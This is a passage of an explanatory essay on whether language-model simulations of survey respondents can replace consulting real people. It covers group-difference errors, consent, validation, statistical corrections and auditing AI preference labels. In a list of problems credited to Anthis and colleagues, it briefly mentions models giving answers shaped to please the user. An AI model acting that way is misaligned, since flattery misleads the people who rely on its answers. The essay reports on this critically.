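Chen and colleagues found that their models exaggerated how much a person's group determines their opinions. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' answers to a question about men's and women's roles, but they explained 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models. Larger models were no better. A bank that relied on this simulation would conclude that trust in banks is a partisan issue, though the share of real people with a great deal of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political groups.

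The researchers also calculated the gap between the highest and lowest group on each question, and report that the models typically made it two to four times too large. This figure is probably inflated, because they calculated the human gaps from many thousands of people but the simulated ones from about 100 profiles per question, and small groups differ a lot by chance. If seven groups had 14 members each, and each member had a 20% probability of giving a certain answer, the highest and lowest groups would typically be more than 25 percentage points apart. Even a perfect simulation would therefore have seemed to exaggerate the gaps. But chance would account for only around 6% of the variation in answers about banks, far less than 67%.

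No single multiplier seems to correct the differences between simulated groups, although earlier research found one that removed most of GPT-4's error in the size of treatment effects. Pew's results also fit a pattern of exaggerated group differences, which shrinking every gap could reduce, but other studies have found the opposite error. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tested how much demographic information a simulated survey needs, and found that models made groups look more alike than they are. The models kept the differences in people's circumstances but flattened or even reversed differences in their attitudes. The problem was worst for religious affiliation and ethnic origin.

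*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) addresses this question most directly, comparing three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. Whether the models compressed or exaggerated group differences depended on the topic, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Shrinking the predicted gaps between groups would therefore make predictions more accurate on some topics and less accurate on others, and the council couldn't know in advance which kind of topic it had.

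Ratto also reports that the models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. So if the council had a survey, assuming that people who depend on the bus think the same as everyone else would, on average, be more accurate than using the models, even though that assumption is obviously poor. The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions, their answers failed to show real differences between groups in reported access to services, which a council needs to know about before it changes a service.

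### A correct majority and a wrong minority

Suppose the town has 1,000 residents, 100 of whom depend on the two bus lines, and the council's simulation is exactly right about the other 900.

| Residents | Number | Real support | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely take the bus | 900 | 70% | 70% |
| Depend on the bus | 100 | 20% | 60% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 65% | 69% |

The simulation correctly predicts that most residents support the minibuses, and its overall figure is only 4 points too high. That is about the margin of error of a poll of 600 people, so the simulation would pass most checks. But it also predicts that most of the people who would lose their transport support the minibuses, when the vast majority are opposed.

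The overall figure hides this mistake because each group's error counts only in proportion to its size. An error of 40 points in a tenth of the town moves the total by 4 points. If only 20 residents depended on the bus, the simulation could be wrong about all of them and the total would move by at most 2 points. The people most affected by a decision are often few, so a prediction can be accurate for the whole population and still be wrong about them.

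A real poll of 600 residents would also get an overall figure near 65%. But it would include about 60 people who depend on the bus, and their answers would show clearly that most of them object. The poll's sampling error is larger for this group than for the whole town, but the council can calculate its likely size. The council can't tell from the simulation's output how wrong the model is about the group.

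The direction of the error in this example is also plausible. Peng and colleagues' twins were too favorable to technology, and a model that misses differences in access to services may not account for residents without smartphones.

### Being predicted and being asked

Even if a better model correctly predicted that 80% of the people who depend on the bus would object, the council still wouldn't have consulted anyone. Similarly, correctly predicting that a friend would lend you her car doesn't entitle you to take it without asking, because only she can give you permission.

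Asking people also lets them reject the question. A resident might say that minibuses would be fine if people could book them by phone, or that the council should first explain why it cut the evening service. Either reply could lead to a better plan. Simulated respondents seem less likely to reply this way. When Kuric and colleagues compared how people and models explained their choices of design, the models' explanations never expressed open dislike of all the options or personal aversions, such as not wanting to share the information a design asked for. The researchers attribute this to training that makes models helpful and harmless.

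People can also change their minds. A resident who supports the minibuses may reconsider after hearing a neighbor explain how she gets to the hospital, and an opponent may reconsider after learning what the half-empty buses cost. A model could simulate this discussion and predict its outcome, but the residents affected by the result would not have heard the arguments.

Finally, people can hold the council accountable. Someone who warned at a public meeting that the app would leave her stranded can come back a year later and ask what the council did about it, go to a newspaper, or vote against the councillors. A simulated resident can't do any of this, and the real residents may not know that the council predicted their views, in which case they can't correct a mistake.

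How much weight this argument deserves depends on the decision. A company choosing between two icons doesn't need its users' permission, so it only needs the prediction to be accurate. The argument is also weaker against replacing polls than against replacing public meetings. Most people never take part in a given poll, and those who do answer fixed questions and rarely hear what came of it. But polls give respondents a chance to surprise the people who commissioned them. Courtney Kennedy, who heads methods at Pew, says in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) that "Polling is fundamentally about humans", and that Pew does not use AI to simulate public opinion.

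In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviews Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team studied when political parties can use simulated focus groups. A party may test a slogan on simulated voters without wronging anyone, since real voters will judge it later. Letting simulated voters decide which problems belong in the party's program is harder to defend, because real voters can then react only to the problems that simulated voters selected.

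### Views that nobody would otherwise hear

Supporters of simulation can argue that the realistic alternative is often no consultation. Public meetings attract people with free evenings, and a small town may not be able to afford a poll. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center points out that simulated constituents can answer questions nobody has asked before and immediately explain their reasoning, and that a model can generate more data about populations too small to measure well.

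That last advantage is doubtful. Generating another 50 simulated members of a small group only repeats what the model already contains, whereas interviewing another 50 real members provides new information about the group. The studies by Pew and Ratto also suggest that the model is often wrong about minorities and disadvantaged people, the groups for which a council is least likely to have survey data that could reveal the mistake.

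The reply is more convincing if the council uses the simulation to collect reasons instead of votes. Suppose a simulated resident objects that some people can't book a minibus because they have no smartphone. The council can check whether that is true, and the objection is useful even if the model's estimate of how many residents would raise it is badly wrong. Before the plan is final, a simulation can bring up concerns that nobody at the town hall has thought of. The simulation does harm if the council reports that it has consulted 10,000 simulated residents and cancels the meeting.

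A more ambitious idea is to give people digital representatives, models that represent them in decisions they have no time to follow. This would meet part of the objection about permission if each person chose to have a representative, could see its answers and could overrule it, much like appointing someone to vote on your behalf. Residents have none of these powers over a twin that a council builds from their records without telling them, even if it runs on the same model and gives the same answers.

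Such representatives would also have to be accurate. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into AI, is developing a Digital Twin Evaluation Framework to test this. According to eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government*, the framework is meant to address whether a model really represents a population or just produces "a fluent stereotype". The council could use such a test to decide whether to trust a prediction about the people who depend on the bus, but it would still have to ask those people whether they have agreed to let a model speak for them.

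## Checking a simulated judgment against people

To find out whether a model represents the residents who depend on the bus, the council has to ask some of them and compare their answers with the model's. If the model predicts their views on fares well, that is good evidence that it represents them on fares, some evidence that it represents them on timetables, and weak evidence that it represents bus users in another town. It doesn't show what any one passenger wants.

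Researchers can validate a model only for a particular use, so the comparison with people has to cover the quantity, population and kind of question involved in that use. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) reports that Luke Hewitt, who worked on the *Nature* study, tells users to ask whether their case is close enough to those on which researchers have already validated the model. He doesn't think anyone can be confident of that yet in most cases.

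A company that has checked its simulated customers on opinions still has to check them on preferences. Nicole Meister, whom Miller also interviewed, found that a model predicts a group's answers better if it first sees how the group answered related questions, but that this helps less with preferences than with opinions. Someone who thinks self-driving cars are bad probably distrusts other technology too, whereas someone who likes war books may or may not like mysteries.

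### Which check for which use

| Use | What has to match | Human answers needed | What the model has to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing messages for a pilot study | The order of the effects | Effects of similar messages, including some that the model ranked low | A random choice, or the staff's own ranking |
| Estimating a mean | The average answer | A random sample of the population, asked the same question | The average of that sample alone |
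| Estimating a distribution | The share of people who give each answer | The same, for every condition and group of interest | The pooled human answers |
| Labeling pairs of AI answers | Which answer people choose, and how often | Several people's choices on a random sample of the pairs | Always picking the longer answer, and using one person's choice to predict another's |
| Predicting one person | The person's departures from the average | The person's own answers to similar questions, some asked twice | The item mean, and the person's earlier answers |

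A model that passes one of these checks still needs to be tested on the others. Based on the *Nature* archive, GPT-4 would pass the first, though its simulated effects were about twice the real size. Li and Ji showed that realistic answers don't reliably indicate accurate effects.

In the first check, a researcher who tests only the model's three highest-ranked messages will learn whether those three work, but not whether a rejected message would have worked better. If the researcher adds one or two of the rejected messages, chosen at random, the pilot also tests the model.

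### Stable but wrong

A vendor can show that its simulation gives the same results every week without surveying anyone. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes how Steffen Jahn and colleagues tested whether such stable results are also accurate. They ran the same 123-variable survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, each with a new sample of people from Prolific, an online platform for paid participants. They also generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini.

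Stability depended heavily on how the simulated respondents were generated. When one prompt produced a whole batch, the results passed 59% of the consistency checks between waves. Generating the respondents one after another raised this to 75%. A two-stage method, which first created a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, reached 86%, close to the 87% for people. But agreement with people scored below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated conditions, and the better methods improved it much less than they improved stability.

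Repeating a simulation reveals random differences between runs, but not errors that all runs share. Stability is still worth checking first because the check takes little effort, and if two runs disagree, at least one must be wrong. Jahn and colleagues found that demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable, while perceptions of products and relationships between variables were much less stable.

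The human benchmark can be wrong too. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, discusses a similar comparison by Pew and asks whether we should trust an online panel's answers. This is a fair question, since its members are not a random sample of the public. But researchers can study who joins a panel and partly correct for it, and anyone who wants to rely on the simulation still has to explain why it disagrees with the panel.

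### Correcting a simulated average

A user who has some human answers can do more with them than accept or reject the model. Suppose a city is considering the same change to its buses:

1. It simulates 50,000 residents. Predicted support averages 69%.
2. It picks 500 of these residents at random and asks them. Support is 66%.
3. It compares each person's answer with the model's prediction for that person. The predictions for these 500 people average 70%, so the mean human-minus-model error is −4 points.
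4. It adds this error to the simulated mean, which gives 65%.

The correction removes the model's average bias, whatever caused it. The result is a point lower than the survey because the model predicted slightly more support among the 500 than in the whole city, which suggests that the random sample happened to include a few too many supporters.

If the model is poor, that hint is worth little, and the city should give it less weight. Hullman and colleagues describe a more general version, called prediction-powered inference, with an adjustable weight λ:

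corrected mean = human mean − λ × (simulated mean of the people asked − simulated mean of everyone)

With λ = 1, this is the four-step calculation above, which gives 65%. If the city sets λ = 0, it ignores the model and keeps the 66%.

The best weight depends on how well the model predicts individuals. Let *n* be the number of people asked, *s* the standard deviation of their answers, *m* the standard deviation of the predictions, and *r* the correlation between answers and predictions across people. If there are many more simulated cases than human ones, the variance of the corrected mean (its average squared error) is:

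variance = (*s*² + λ²*m*² − 2λ*rsm*) / *n*

This variance is smallest when λ = *rs*/*m*, which leaves *s*²(1 − *r*²)/*n*. Without the model it would be *s*²/*n*, so using the model at best multiplies the variance by 1 − *r*².

| Correlation across people | Variance that remains | People needed to match a survey of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 960 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 750 |
| 0.78 | 39% | about 390 |

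The first row is roughly the correlation that Peng and colleagues' twins achieved. In the city's survey of 500, a correlation of 0.2 would shrink the margin of error from 4.2 points to 4.1. The last row matches the retest ceiling in Twin-2K-500, so on similar questions even a perfect model of each person's stable views would save only about three fifths of the interviews. GPT-4's correlation of 0.81 in the *Nature* archive doesn't belong in this table because it was calculated across experimental effects rather than individual people's answers.

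The weight can determine whether the model helps. When the predictions vary as much as people's answers do, adding the full mean error (λ = 1) reduces the variance only if the correlation between them is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.2, it makes the variance 1.6 times as large as without the model.

In real studies, model predictions have only modestly reduced the number of human answers needed. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by David Broska and colleagues that added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. For a simple mean, a gain of that size would require a correlation of roughly 0.35 between predicted and human decisions. Another team started from 100 human answers in two large social surveys and gained up to 14%.

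The method requires that the people asked be a random sample of the population the city simulates, or that the city know how the sample differs from that population and weight the answers accordingly. If the city hears only from people who answer online surveys, it will correct the model toward their views. The model also must not have been trained on the answers used for the correction.

A correction for the whole city doesn't correct the model's error for each group. If a tenth of residents depend on the bus, the city has to estimate the model's error for them from only about 50 answers. It could interview a larger share of them, as long as it gives each of their answers less weight in the overall figure.

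Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers who have collected enough human answers to estimate the bias would be just as happy with those answers alone. At a correlation of 0.2, adding model predictions to a small survey probably isn't worth the extra complexity. It might be worth it for a study that costs millions, since the predictions cost little.

### What an uncorrected average is worth

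Many users will have no human answers to correct the model with. For them, the useful comparison is between the model's bias and the random error of a small survey.

The average of *n* randomly chosen people typically misses the true mean by 1/√*n* standard deviations. A simulation with thousands of respondents has almost no random error left, but it keeps its bias. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, averaged over the 164 outcomes. The two errors are equal when:

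*n* = 1 / 0.352² ≈ 8

The uncorrected twins were therefore about as accurate as a random sample of eight people. Peng and colleagues, using rounder numbers, estimate about ten. On a yes-or-no question that splits a town evenly, a bias of 0.352 standard deviations is nearly 18 percentage points. The bias would have to be no more than 5 points to match a random sample of 100 people, and no more than 1.6 to match 1,000.

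Eight is only a rough figure for this set of questions. Averaging the squared errors would give a number somewhat below eight, because squaring gives large misses more weight. But the twins did much better on some outcomes than on others, and a simulation with a bias of 0.1 standard deviations is as accurate as a sample of 100 people. Users can't tell which kind of question they have without asking people. The comparison also assumes that the eight people are a random sample, and eight regulars at council meetings could easily be further from public opinion than the twins.

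The usual formula for a confidence interval measures only how much the answers would vary if the model ran again, so 10,000 simulated answers give a margin of error of about one percentage point. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) describes a method that uses human data to decide how many simulated answers to count when calculating the interval. If a simulation is as informative as a survey of eight people, its interval should be about as wide as that survey's, however many answers the model has generated.

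### Experiments with real and simulated answers

The same correction works for treatment effects. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) shows why researchers might need it. It uses two experiments from Peng and colleagues' project, each with about 600 people. Both compared an opt-in version, where people have to sign up, with an opt-out version, where they take part unless they decline. GPT-5.4 received each participant's full persona and estimated the probability that the person would register as an organ donor or choose green energy under each version.

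| Experiment | Effect among people | Effect among twins |
|---|---|---|
| Organ donation | about 4 points | −28 points |
| Green energy | about 25 points | −20 points |

The twins got the direction of the effect wrong in both experiments, even though default effects are among the best-known findings in behavioral science. The human effect for organ donation is small enough that its direction is uncertain, but the green energy result is a clear failure, and a company that relied on the twins would have chosen the wrong default.

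van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, propose a design that can use such predictions without inheriting their errors. The researchers generate predictions for every participant but observe the real outcomes of only some of them. They treat the predictions as auxiliary measurements, much as a medical trial might use a patient's age to make its estimate more precise. The human outcomes determine the effect, and the predictions only adjust for chance differences between the people the researchers observed and everyone else.

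The estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are very inaccurate, because the researchers choose at random whose outcomes to observe. Over many repetitions, the predictions for the observed people would average the same as the predictions for all participants, so the adjustment would average zero. In the green energy experiment, the corrected effect would still average 25 points. But bad predictions can make the estimate less precise if the researchers give them too much weight.

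van Loon and Kanopka work out when several versions of this estimator improve precision, including one that sets a separate weight for each experimental condition. Their software also helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and predictions. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) takes a similar approach and finds that models' predictions contained useful information about the outcomes in its case studies.

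In the abstract of a Harvard talk, *Using LLMs as a Source of Behavioral Data*, van Loon (2026) argues that simulated participants alone offer little evidence in experiments meant to test a theory, but that ignoring how well models often predict behavior would be irresponsible. Using human outcomes to correct simulated ones addresses both points, but it is little help to someone who wants to avoid human participants altogether.

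### Auditing preference labels

Preference labels are easier to check than forecasts about stakeholders because the developer already has the pairs of answers that need labels and can draw a random sample of them. The council has no full list of the questions it will want to ask, so it can't do the same. Hullman and colleagues describe an approach of this kind by Benjamin Manning and John Horton, who defined a complete set of scenarios and collected human answers for a random sample. They used part of the sample to choose the best prompts and the rest to measure accuracy. The accuracy estimate is valid for the whole set even if the model has memorized some of the scenarios.

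A developer can do the same with its pairs. It should set aside some of the human labels before it writes the labeling prompt, and use them only to score the final version. If it keeps adjusting the prompt until the score on those labels goes up, the score will overstate how well the model agrees with people. Madden recommends preregistering the human baseline, and the developer could also write down in advance what score will count as good enough.

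Several people should judge each pair, and some should judge it twice, to show how much agreement is possible. A labeler that agrees with people 65% of the time may be excellent if two people agree with each other only 61% of the time, but poor if they do so 90% of the time. For comparison, the developer should also score some rules that involve no judgment, such as always picking the longer answer.

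A high overall score can hide a consistent bias. Suppose a labeler matches people's choices on 900 of 1,000 pairs. In 300 of the pairs, one answer is more formal than the other, and people choose the formal answer half the time. If all 100 errors favor the formal answer, the labeler chooses it in 250 of those 300 pairs, or 83%.

Such errors can distort research too. In a demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels with 90% accuracy biased the result of a later analysis by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A developer should therefore compare the labeler's choices with people's separately for pairs that differ in length, in tone, in confidence and so on. Where the human sample reveals a bias, the average difference between the human and model labels (human minus model) estimates its size.

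Measuring agreement for each group of evaluators takes more data than measuring it overall. If a labeler agrees with people on 80% of 400 randomly chosen judgments, the margin of error is about 4 points. For a group that provided 40 of those judgments, it is about 12, so the labeler could be much worse for this group without this showing up in the audit. Having a few members of the group judge hundreds of pairs each wouldn't fix this, because their judgments would reveal little about the rest of the group.

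Individual evaluators' scores vary even more by chance. Even if the labeler's true agreement rate with each evaluator is 80%, it could easily agree with one on 12 of 20 pairs and with another on 19. Before concluding that the labeler fails certain people, the developer should check whether the scores vary more than chance would produce, or ask the evaluators with the lowest scores to judge more pairs.

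The audit should also include altered pairs of answers. Swapping the order of two answers shows whether the labeler picks whichever comes first. For pairs where it does, the label contains no information about quality, and the developer could record a tie. If answers are padded or reworded, people need to choose between them again, since the changes may affect their choices too.

If the labels are probabilities, people should choose the first answer about 70% of the time across the pairs where the labeler gives it a 70% chance of being preferred. Each new version of the labeler needs a new audit.

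### Pilot studies and questions nobody can check

Jacy Anthis and colleagues make the optimists' case in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They attribute the failures of simulation to five problems that they consider solvable:

- answers that vary too little
- systematic errors about particular groups
- answers shaped to please the user
- humanlike answers that come from processes unlike people's
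- poor performance in unfamiliar settings

They point out that most studies have tried only a small fraction of the methods that could improve accuracy. One such method is to ask the model to predict people's answers as an expert would, instead of answering as a respondent. They expect this method to become more useful as developers train models more heavily to be assistants.

Anthis and colleagues think that simulations are already good enough for pilot studies and exploratory research, where mistakes matter less. The *Nature* study, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks. It also tested three uses on its archives: pilot testing, choosing which interventions to try, and identifying effects that need replication. In all three, simulation can help researchers decide what to study with people.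 Hewitt tells Miller that if he were designing a message to increase trust in vaccines, he would definitely simulate the experiment first and use the results to add to his intuition.

This argument is strong because the model only has to pick a better message slightly more often than the staff would have. But the screening can go wrong if researchers treat a statistically significant simulated effect as a sign that a message works. Hullman and colleagues report that models in Cui and colleagues' project reproduced up to 81% of the significant main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Suppose 10 of 100 possible messages work. At those rates, about 8 of the 10 good messages and 75 of the 90 others would pass the screening. Fewer than a tenth of the messages that passed would work, so the screening would be no better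 than picking at random.

That calculation is pessimistic, because the two rates may come from different models and some of the effects that were not significant may be real but small. Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by ranking the messages by predicted effect instead of counting significant results. But ranking is hardest when the real effects are small and close together, as they often are. In another set of simulations that Hullman and colleagues describe, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both mistakes were on smaller effects.

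A good average score can also come mostly from experiments whose results were easy to guess. Anthis and colleagues note that the 2024 version of the *Nature* study didn't report how well the model did on results that people found hard to predict, where researchers could learn the most from it. They suggest that researchers publish simulated predictions alongside expert forecasts before collecting human data. This would test whether the model adds anything to expert judgment and would prevent researchers from reporting only the successes.

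Simulations are hardest to check against people in what Anthis and colleagues call "human-impossible" studies, such as a test of a nationwide policy change that no government would let researchers run. They propose checking the parts that researchers can study. Before simulating a country's response to a new tax, for example, researchers could test whether the model predicts how people react to the announcement, discuss it with friends and change their spending.

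These checks can show that a simulation is wrong but not that it is right, because it can get each part right and still get the connections between them wrong. The models Li and Ji tested tied people's actions much too closely to their beliefs. An error like that might do little harm in a simulation of one decision but grow in a simulation of a whole country, where each person's actions influence other people's beliefs.

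Some simulated answers can't be checked until later, and others can never be checked. Recht distinguishes forecasts, which predict something countable that hasn't happened yet, from measurements of something as hard to pin down as public opinion. If the council records a simulated forecast of how many residents will book a minibus in the first year, it can compare the forecast with the bookings a year later. It can never check a simulation of how residents would feel today if the council had not cut the evening service.
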